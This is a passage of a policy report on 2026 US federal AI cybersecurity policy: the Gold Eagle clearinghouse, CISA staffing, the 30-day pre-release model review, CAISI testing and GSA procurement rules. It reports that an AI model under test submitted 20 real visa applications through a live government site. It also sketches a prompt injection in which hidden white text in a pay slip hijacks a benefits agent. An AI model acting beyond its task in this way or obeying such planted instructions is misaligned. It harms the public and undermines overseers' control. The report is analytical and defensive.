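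Reports enter through CERT/CC's VINCE system. Software analyzes and ranks them, then passes them to CERT/CC's staff for possible disclosure to the product's maker. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts and that, without more of them, reports could wait weeks or months. Human review would then be a bottleneck for Gold Eagle, as it is for Glasswing.

Outside specialists disagreed about which of its jobs are worth doing. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the worry about invalid reports was outdated because users of Mythos and similar models had become better at filtering them out. The outside firms' 94 percent figure supports him, but curl's later experience suggests that maintainers still need someone to remove reports that aren't security problems. Deconfliction looks less promising because, as Moussouris pointed out,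 researchers around the world will scan whatever they like. She thought coordinating the government's own scans was a more realistic goal.

Gold Eagle got the most support for its potential to help people prioritize patches. Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so they can advise a water utility, for example, on what to fix first. If an industrial controller can't be patched, they can suggest another protection.

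Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for a government clearinghouse. IBM and Red Hat have launched a joint coordination project, and the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each launched one too. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this business. Still, Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government didn't put more resources into existing channels.

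Moussouris warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws is also a target for thieves. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that members of Congress questioned financial regulators in December about their defenses after a breach of a Treasury system. That breach may make companies more reluctant to share unpatched flaws with a program that the Treasury leads. It isn't evidence that Gold Eagle's reports are exposed, because VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough to use it.

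Trump's order itself gave the Treasury the lead, most likely because of banking. Cybersecurity Dive notes that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the Treasury already works closely with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the project as a way to protect financial institutions, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) took this as a sign that finance would be one of the main beneficiaries.

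That makes sense for a flaw in banking software but makes less sense for one in ParcelDesk. Moussouris argued that researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA, and that the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the mission. Stamos said Congress had given the job to CISA, and that the administration should instead restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships.

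### Who would do the work?

CISA has lost more than a third of its staff, Axios reported in April, and faced a proposed budget cut of $707 million. The staff losses matter more as AI finds more flaws, because CISA employees have to check findings, persuade vendors to act and help breached agencies.

By autumn, CISA was trying to rebuild. In October it published a strategy that set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress, and that focused more sharply on threats to critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November it told staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and about its own ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). A review can show where CISA is short of people, but hiring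 and training them takes longer, and the attacks CISA described on November 30 were already under way.

The US Tech Force offers a quicker way to hire. The federal Office of Personnel Management announced it in December 2025 as a plan to bring about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years. They could run scans, build tools and fix an agency's own code, but they would be less able to replace the people CISA lost. Software makers have usually known an analyst for years before they trust that person enough to call in an emergency, and a recruit on a two-year term would leave at about the time that trust began to form.

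On October 4, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. Its staff may still contribute out of public view. But a utility that finds a serious flaw with AI could now reasonably call CISA, the Treasury or the White House, and only CISA is responsible for ordering civilian agencies to fix it.

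The administration has responded to criticism of Gold Eagle by saying that the departments share the work. Its July announcement listed CISA and the Pentagon alongside the Treasury and said the clearinghouse used existing authorities and resources. In an August fact sheet, CISA said it was helping to run Gold Eagle and that the program would reduce risk to essential software. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised coordination at unprecedented speed and scale. CISA's involvement partly answers the complaint that the Treasury lacks expertise, but relying on existing resources does little to answer critics who think those resources are too small.

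The federal chief information officer told Nextgov in August 2025 that AI might help make up for the government's staff losses. It may do so for routine work such as summarizing logs. But when used to find vulnerabilities, Glasswing's models have so far created more work than reviewers and maintainers could keep up with.

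## How does the government review frontier models before release, and why within 30 days?

Developers voluntarily submit their models for review, and officials get up to 30 days to test them, mainly for their ability to break into computers. The limit is a political compromise. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and nothing in the final order ties the limit to how long testing or patching takes. Thirty days is probably enough for a first round of tests. It is too short for most organizations to fix the flaws that a new model reveals, and most wouldn't have access to the model during the review.

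### From a developer's question to its trusted partners

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is training a model with strong hacking skills. The company plans to give the model to 40 outside security teams on May 1, 2027, and to start selling it to the public on June 15. Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, Larkfield can start by asking the government whether its model is a covered frontier model.

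Larkfield has to ask because the test is classified. Some other laws use a measure that developers can check themselves. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points to laws in California, New York and Illinois that define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as many. The count is a rough guide to danger, since a modest model trained on security work may be better at hacking than a huge general one. Testing hacking ability directly is more relevant, but Larkfield cannot predict the result.

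The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA's director. The order describes this as setting the threshold, which in effect decides which models pass it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the NSA, the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for building the test. CISA is short of staff and the Treasury doesn't specialize in hacking, so the NSA probably does most of the technical work.

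The government may also be using a narrower definition than the one in the order. Axios reported in August that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Open-weight models would then fall outside the review, even though nobody can recall them after release. If "state of the art" means as good as the best model available, the threshold also rises as models improve, so a model released in March could be covered while an equally capable one released in December would not be. That makes sense if officials want to catch only new dangers, but attackers could still use the December model to break into an agency that hadn't patched its servers.

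If the NSA's director decides that Larkfield's model is covered, Larkfield can give the government access from April 1. Latham & Watkins stresses that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public launch, so Larkfield would need a version worth testing 75 days before it could sell the model to the public.

The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risks such as an employee leaking the model. It doesn't specify whether "access" means an account on Larkfield's servers or a copy of the weights. Testers can do more with the weights, but anyone who stole the government's copy could run the model without Larkfield's safeguards. Latham & Watkins expects limits on such access to affect whether developers take part.

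Larkfield and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated aims for early access are to promote secure innovation and make critical infrastructure more secure, which could favor a power company or a maker of hospital software. In August it was unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

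The review doesn't give Larkfield's model a pass or fail. Section 3 gives officials no power to stop the release, and the order doesn't specify what should happen if testers find something alarming on day 29. Officials can ask Larkfield to add safeguards or delay the release, but if the company refuses, they would need another law to stop it.

### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said the government didn't have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark, but it doesn't require the framework to be kept secret or published.

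| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| The order | Public |
| The benchmark and the threshold for a covered model | Classified |
| The framework's rules for access and confidentiality | Not classified by the order, but unpublished |
| The names of trusted partners | Unpublished |
| The list of covered models | Unpublished |

The government has good reason to classify the benchmark. If the exact tasks were public, Larkfield could train the model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which skills worry the NSA. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules on how a developer applies or how officials protect its secrets. Only companies that join the process learn these rules, so others have to guess. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

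The distinction also matters in court because, under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold a properly classified record on that ground alone but needs another exemption, such as those for trade secrets or internal deliberations, to withhold an unclassified one. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the records by September 3 (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

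### The testing center that came first

The government was testing frontier models well before the order. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It now appears on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the site, it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

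On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test their models before and after public release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that later that month the department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation.

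Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies that signed saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps." A day before the agreements, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described one possible step under discussion, a plan to require the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. The plan would have screened models for federal use, but the June order contains no such requirement.

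A group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) does the testing under CAISI's oversight. Its staff come from several agencies, including the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, so that a cyber specialist and a biologist can examine the same model. *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that TRAINS hadn't disclosed which benchmarks it would use. The same article described CAISI's comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, which combined nine public benchmarks in fields including cybersecurity, coding and mathematics. CAISI did the comparison in April and published it on May 1.

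### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details, which came from unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

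Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models through its public tests (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

CAISI continued to publish some of its work. NIST's publication list includes assessments of two Chinese models released after the order, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and new guidance on evaluating AI. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it says the center stopped publishing its research. The pause seems to have mainly affected reviews of American models, though it may also have affected some work on Chinese ones. Democratic congressman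 Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)).

Keeping test results secret may be justified for an unreleased American model, because attackers could learn from a detailed report what to try on the day the model comes out. Secrecy makes less sense once the model is on sale and anyone can test it. Without published results, outsiders can't check whether the government's tests are any good, and a bank choosing a model loses a source of advice independent of the seller.

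CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

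Moving the testers closer to the White House might get their warnings to decision-makers sooner, but it might also make the warnings harder to give, because the White House has promised to speed up AI. None of these reports describes a test result that officials changed or suppressed for political reasons.

### Which models has the government reviewed?

Three cases are known from the summer of 2026, and all began before officials finished the framework.

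The first case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Forlini reports that the government effectively took both models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before allowing them back. Ramkumar said on PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could write prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. This was the first known time the government had in effect told a leading AI company to shut off a model.

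Officials acted under export-control law after Fable 5 had reached the public, and Anthropic could not simply decline, as a company can with the voluntary review in section 3. Larkfield would know about this when deciding whether to volunteer its own model. A company that refuses a voluntary test may worry that officials will use a compulsory power later, when a shutdown would lose it customers.

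The other two cases look more like ordinary cooperation. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Neither case shows how many days the testers had, what they found, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

On August 4, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Their agreement is some evidence that large developers found the terms tolerable, though outsiders can't tell how much it commits them to.

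Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). None of the applications went through. In October the White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force with an added demand, which it called compulsory, that developers disclose such incidents and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, attribute this shift to Anthropic's reports. The White House statement didn't specify any penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

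The demand was about reporting incidents, not submitting models for review, so it didn't make section 3 compulsory. But it will do little to reassure companies that expect voluntary rules to eventually become mandatory.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 that would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies up to 90 days with a new model. He postponed the signing hours before the announcement, CyberScoop reported. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, says the delay reportedly followed objections from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

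Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost overall, because the rest of the order was nearly the same and people still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

One reason to allow 90 days is that testers need time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, even though a standard set of hacking tasks may take only days to run. If they give it poor tools in the first week, they may conclude that it can't break into a network when a patient attacker could use it to do so. They may also want to retest after the developer adds a safeguard. Anyone who uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software also needs time to get it fixed before the public can use the same model to find it.

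Delaying a model's launch can lose its developer money. Suppose Larkfield's model will be competitive for 180 days before a better one appears. If a review delayed the launch by 90 days, the company would lose half of that time. A 30-day delay would use up a sixth, and a 14-day delay about 8 percent. The actual loss could be smaller, because the company can prepare the launch during the review and customers may still buy an older model. A review may also take less time, since the period is "up to" 30 days.

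The delay does more harm because Chinese rivals don't have to wait for the NSA. A bank or hospital that wants the best model for finding its own flaws also has to wait, while attackers keep using the models they already have. This harm to defenders deserves more weight than it might seem to, because the order makes trusted partners wait too. The 40 security teams Larkfield wants to help would spend April without the model.

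Experience with Chinese models suggests that testers can learn something useful within a month. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on May 1. It released preliminary findings on Kimi K3 in July, the month that model came out. The joint evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The Kimi K3 findings are only preliminary, though, and a quick test provides better evidence when it detects a dangerous skill than when it finds none.

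### Does a head start leave enough time to patch?

A head start helps defenders only if they install fixes before attackers have an equally good model. The simple calculation below relies on assumptions, some based on measurements.

- The clock starts when the government gets the model, and trusted partners get it when the review ends.
- Partners need 10 days to find and confirm a flaw. This is a guess.
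- The software's maker needs 14 days to write a patch, about the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws found by Mythos.
- Users need 43 days to install it everywhere, which is Verizon's median for fixing known exploited flaws.
- Attackers get an equal model after 90 or 180 days. Khanna wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind American ones, and some of the best are open-weight.

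The repair takes 67 days from the day the partners get the model.

| Government review | Fixes installed | If attackers have an equal model on day 90 | If attackers have an equal model on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 81 | 9 days to spare | 99 days to spare |
| 30 days | Day 97 | 7 days late | 83 days to spare |
| 90 days | Day 157 | 67 days late | 23 days to spare |

On these assumptions, a longer review leaves defenders worse off, because foreign developers keep working while the partners wait. The draft's 90-day review period would have used up most of the defenders' lead even if rivals needed six months to catch up.

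The answer changes if the government uses the review period to look for flaws itself. Officials could then report flaws from the first day, and users would have the fixes by day 67 whatever the length of the review. The case for a long review is strongest if, in addition, the public gets the model as soon as the review ends and attackers immediately get around its safeguards, as officials feared with Fable 5. Users would then be exposed for 53 days after a 14-day review and 37 days after a 30-day review. With a 90-day review, they would have finished patching 23 days before the launch.

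Whether officials may search for flaws in this way depends on the unpublished framework's rules for using the model. If they may only measure the model's skill, the 30 days give nobody a head start on patching.

The average organization takes longer than the whole 30-day review just to install a patch, but civilian agencies could be faster. If an agency meets CISA's new three-day deadline for the most urgent flaws, the same sequence takes 10, 14 and 3 days, or 27 in all, which just fits inside the review. This requires the software's maker to write the patch on time and the agency to know where all its servers are.

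The time between the trusted partners' access and the public launch may therefore matter more than the government's 30 days, but the order sets no minimum for it. Anthropic chose to give its partners about two months with Mythos Preview before releasing a public version with more guardrails in June. Even then, maintainers had patched only a small share of the open-source flaws reported to them, and adding two weeks to the NSA's tests would not have helped fix the rest.

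### The deadlines for agencies

Trump also set deadlines for the agencies. Most of the tasks due in 30 days relied on powers the agencies already had, such as CISA's power to issue directives. Officials got 60 days to expand a hiring program and to produce the benchmark and the framework, which several agencies had to design together. A deadline lets the White House ask for the result on a set day, and makes it harder for an agency to put off a task that comes with no new money.

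| Due | Who | Task | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 | CISA | Issue directives and other guidance for civilian systems | Patching directive issued June 10, 22 days early; progress on wider access to AI tools less clear |
| July 2 | Treasury | Form the vulnerability clearinghouse | Launch announced July 14, 12 days after the deadline |
| July 2 | Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI flaw detection | Unclear |
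| July 2 | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritize the defense of those systems | Unclear |
| July 2 | Defense Department | Prioritize the defense of its systems | Unclear |
| August 1 | Office of Personnel Management | Expand Tech Force hiring of cyber specialists | Unclear |
| August 1 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build the classified benchmark | Can't be checked from outside |
| August 1 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design the voluntary framework | Met, according to the White House |

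The Treasury may have formed the clearinghouse before announcing its launch, so it was at most 12 days late. The White House called the framework complete by August 1, but it may not have been. Forlini described the August 4 meeting as a review of the current draft and couldn't tell whether that draft was final.

CISA's directive is the best evidence in favor of deadlines. It came out eight days after the order and had specific requirements that outsiders could read and criticize. The speed suggests that CISA had already done most of the work, so the order may have sped up approval more than drafting. That is still useful, since finished documents can wait months for approval.

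Other tasks were easy to complete on paper. A department could "prioritize" cyber defense by sending a memo, and nobody could show it had failed. The Treasury could form a clearinghouse without reporting how many flaws it had helped fix. An understaffed agency is especially likely to choose the version of a task it can finish on time. GAO found a similar pattern with zero trust, where more agencies had complete plans than fully tracked their progress.

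The 30-day review carries the same risk because the testers also face a deadline. If Larkfield and two other developers submit models in the week of April 1, the NSA may not have enough people to examine all three fully. It might then run a short list of tasks on each and call the reviews complete. Giving the testers 90 days would ease the pressure but would also make it easier for officials to leave a model in a queue.

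Deadlines seem to work better when someone measures the results, as CISA has done with known exploited flaws since 2021. The White House could do the same for section 3 by publishing how many models the NSA received, how many it tested in full within 30 days, and how many developers changed a model afterward. Publishing these numbers would not reveal any task on the classified benchmark.

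## What must a model pass before a civilian agency may use it?

Before a civilian agency can use a frontier model, the agency needs a contract, a security authorization and, if the model will influence important decisions about people, a risk assessment. No known rule makes pre-release review a condition of federal use or lets it replace any of these steps. OMB's three main memoranda on AI date from 2025, before the review existed, and published accounts of the purchasing clause that took effect in October 2026 don't mention the review. The unpublished framework could contain such a rule, but a company selling to an agency couldn't look it up.

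The review also seems to leave out open-weight models, so an agency that chooses one may be the first part of the government to test it.

Suppose the benefits agency wants software that reads applicants' pay slips and recommends who qualifies. Norwood, a fictional contractor, sells such a service, which runs in a commercial cloud and uses Larkfield's model. The service must pass four checks, some of which can overlap.

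| Gate | Who decides | What they examine | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The contracting officer | Price, data rights, supply chain, documents about the model | No fixed limit; faster under an existing contract |
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP, mostly on an independent assessor's evidence | Security of the cloud service | Often a year or more on the older track; the newer one aims for weeks |
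| Authorization to operate | A senior official at the agency | Remaining risk of the whole system, with its data and users | No fixed limit; often months |
| High-impact assessment | The agency, with its chief AI officer | Whether the model does this particular job well enough | No fixed limit, but due before use |

### The White House's rules for buying and using AI

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. These replaced the Biden administration's memoranda, and the White House (2025) presented them as a way to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. OMB issued a third, M-26-04, in December. The Department of Energy (2026) was still applying M-26-04 in May 2026 and described the two earlier memoranda as the basis for AI policy.

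M-26-04 covers large language models, and its purpose is political as well as technical. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), OMB's director traces it to an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies must require models to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, neither of which is a security requirement.

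To check compliance, the benefits agency would ask Norwood for the model's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. It may also ask how the developer trained and tested the model, but ExecutiveGov reports that OMB advises agencies not to demand the weights. This makes it easier for Larkfield to sell to the government, but the agency has to rely heavily on what Larkfield discloses. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

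Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. M-26-04 will lapse on December 11, 2027 unless OMB acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

### The contract

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. If Norwood already has one, the benefits agency can place an order without negotiating from scratch. Since October 19, 2026, GSA's contracting staff have had to include GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause on language models, in new contracts that involve such models.

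GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or adds it to the regulation. For contracts already signed, the contracting officer decides whether to add the new terms, so a service an agency bought in 2025 could keep running under weaker terms. The deviation applies only to GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys through a different contract has to write its own protections.

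According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product that handles government data. It covers Norwood's service, but it wouldn't apply if Norwood's staff only used a chatbot to write their own emails. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including any that a user accepts by clicking a button.

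The data terms do the most for security. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred companies from using government data to train models for other customers. It also required them to keep government data separate from other customers' data and limit which of their employees could read it. The final clause lets cloud hosts and support staff see government data only as far as the work requires. It also protects information that shows how the government uses a model. For example, a log of 4,000 questions from a benefits agency about one employer could reveal an investigation, even if it named no applicants.

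Norwood must report a material violation within 72 hours. When the contract ends, it must delete the data and anything it made from the data, such as a version of the model trained on old applications. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) suggests agreeing on the format of the deletion record before signing, because a record listing only the uploaded files would miss the retrained model.

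The clause also requires a record of the steps an AI agent took, such as which documents it retrieved, to the extent the system logs them. GSA concedes that the record doesn't faithfully explain the model's internal reasoning. The record would still help an investigator find out whether the agent had opened a document it didn't need.

### What GSA changed, and what contractors still dislike

GSA released its first draft of the clause in early 2026. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the June version as a significant revision. The June version narrowed the clause from AI systems in general to language models. GSA received more than 75 comments on that version and changed it again. The June column below relies mainly on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*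 and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The last column draws on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Subject | First draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models | Banned, along with foreign components | Contractors must favor models from companies incorporated in the US | Foreign-control rules remain, but contractors needn't pass them down to fully open models |
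| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | A stricter duty | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for their compliance with the whole clause | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |

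Contractors objected most strongly to being responsible for models they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members can't guarantee a model's neutrality or stop the developer's employees from reading what users type. Norwood would be in this position with Larkfield's model. The software company Palantir called the underlying assumption "fundamentally flawed and irrational" and urged GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

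Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, had the opposite worry, that the June draft could put duties on a developer that had published its weights for anyone to download and would never see the government's data. The PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, also considered these duties unworkable, though it welcomed a shift toward judging foreign ownership by risk. Robles (2026), in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported a similar mix of approval and complaint from contractors in July.

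The final clause addresses Nvidia's concerns better than Palantir's. A developer that never handles government data now has few duties under the clause, but Norwood remains responsible for carrying it out and must make its "best efforts" to vet the companies it works with. That seems reasonable, since Norwood chose the model and is paid for the service, though it may have little leverage if Larkfield refuses to answer its questions. GSA also capped what Norwood might owe for shutting down the service after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

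Reactions to the final text were warmer. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to unbiased AI principles (Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". She said officials could use that vague phrase to reject a company whose model gave answers they disliked. The same provision lets the government test for safety, so an agency could also use it to look for security problems.

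### FedRAMP and the agency's own authorization

Norwood's service runs in a cloud outside the agency, so it also needs FedRAMP authorization. An independent assessor checks how Norwood encrypts data, controls its employees' access, keeps logs and fixes vulnerabilities. FedRAMP then reviews the evidence. If Larkfield hosts its model in a cloud service that FedRAMP has already authorized, Norwood can use that authorization to meet some of the requirements but still has to show that its own software is secure.

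Other agencies can reuse a FedRAMP assessment instead of repeating it, because federal law tells them to presume it is adequate. But the assessment mainly concerns the service around the model, such as whether Norwood encrypts pay slips properly, rather than whether the model reads them correctly.

Next, a senior official at the benefits agency decides whether to grant an authorization to operate. By signing it, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The agency needs this authorization even if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, where FedRAMP has no role. The official reviews the particular setup, including which records the service can read, who can log in and what happens if the service fails.

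An applicant could hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a pay slip, in white text on a white background, to recommend approval or retrieve other people's records. Norwood might filter out some of these instructions, but probably not all. The official could therefore require that the service have access to only one application at a time and not to the payment database. A hijacked model could still give a bad recommendation about one person, but it couldn't copy three million records.

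The quality of the decision depends on the agency. One official might hire specialists to attack the service for two weeks, while another might read Norwood's documents and sign. An agency short of security staff is more likely to rely on the documents. Both services would have an authorization to operate, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which agency had tested its service.

### Decisions about people's rights and safety

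Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Using a model to recommend who gets benefits would very likely count, but using the same model to summarize the agency's press coverage would not. The classification applies to the use rather than the model, so approval for one task doesn't carry over to another.

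Before the service goes live, the agency has to test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Afterward it must monitor the results, train the staff who use them, provide human oversight and give applicants a way to appeal. The first draft of GSA's clause required contractors to supply the information an agency needs for the impact assessment.

Suppose the agency runs the model on 1,000 old applications whose right answers it knows. The model gets 962 right, or 96 percent, but it is less accurate when pay slips are handwritten. It gets 882 of the 900 applications with printed pay slips right, and only 80 of the 100 with handwritten ones. People with handwritten pay slips would get a wrong recommendation ten times as often as everyone else. The agency could send their applications straight to a caseworker and use the model for the rest.

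No outside body has to approve the assessment. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, with a written justification, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Leaving these decisions to the agency makes some sense, because it knows its own programs best. But the agency also wants to clear its backlog of applications, and the people judging the tool may work for the people who asked for it.

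### Exclusions by country of origin

Some models are excluded before these checks because of where they come from. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025, several federal bodies, including NASA and parts of the Commerce Department, told staff not to use its service on government devices. These were individual agency decisions, but in February members of Congress introduced a bill to ban the app on federal devices generally.

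The security argument against using DeepSeek is strongest for the company's own app, which sends what users type to servers in China. An agency can see the risk of entering tax returns into the app without testing the model. If the agency instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, the data stays with the agency. The remaining question is how the model behaves, which testers can examine, as CAISI has done with several Chinese models.

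GSA's first draft made no such distinction. It allowed only AI "developed and produced in the United States", a definition it took from M-25-22, and banned components that non-US companies had developed or controlled. The rule would have excluded both French and Chinese models, no matter how they performed in tests. It would also have been hard to follow, because AI products often include open-source code written by people in many countries.

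The final clause is more flexible, but its exception for fully open models doesn't cover every open-weight model. The developer must publish the training code and data as well as the weights. Most leading Chinese open models don't meet that standard, so the exception is of little help to a contractor that wants to use one. The exception has some security basis, since outsiders can inspect the training data for signs of tampering. But a model qualifies based on what its developer has published, even if no one has inspected it.

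An origin rule is quick to apply and doesn't require an agency to find a skilled tester. It can also guard against a foreign government's future pressure on a company, which no test of today's model could detect. But a model's origin is weak evidence of whether it is safe to use. The rule would admit an American model with poor protection against hijacking and might exclude a well-secured foreign one.

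### The dispute with Anthropic

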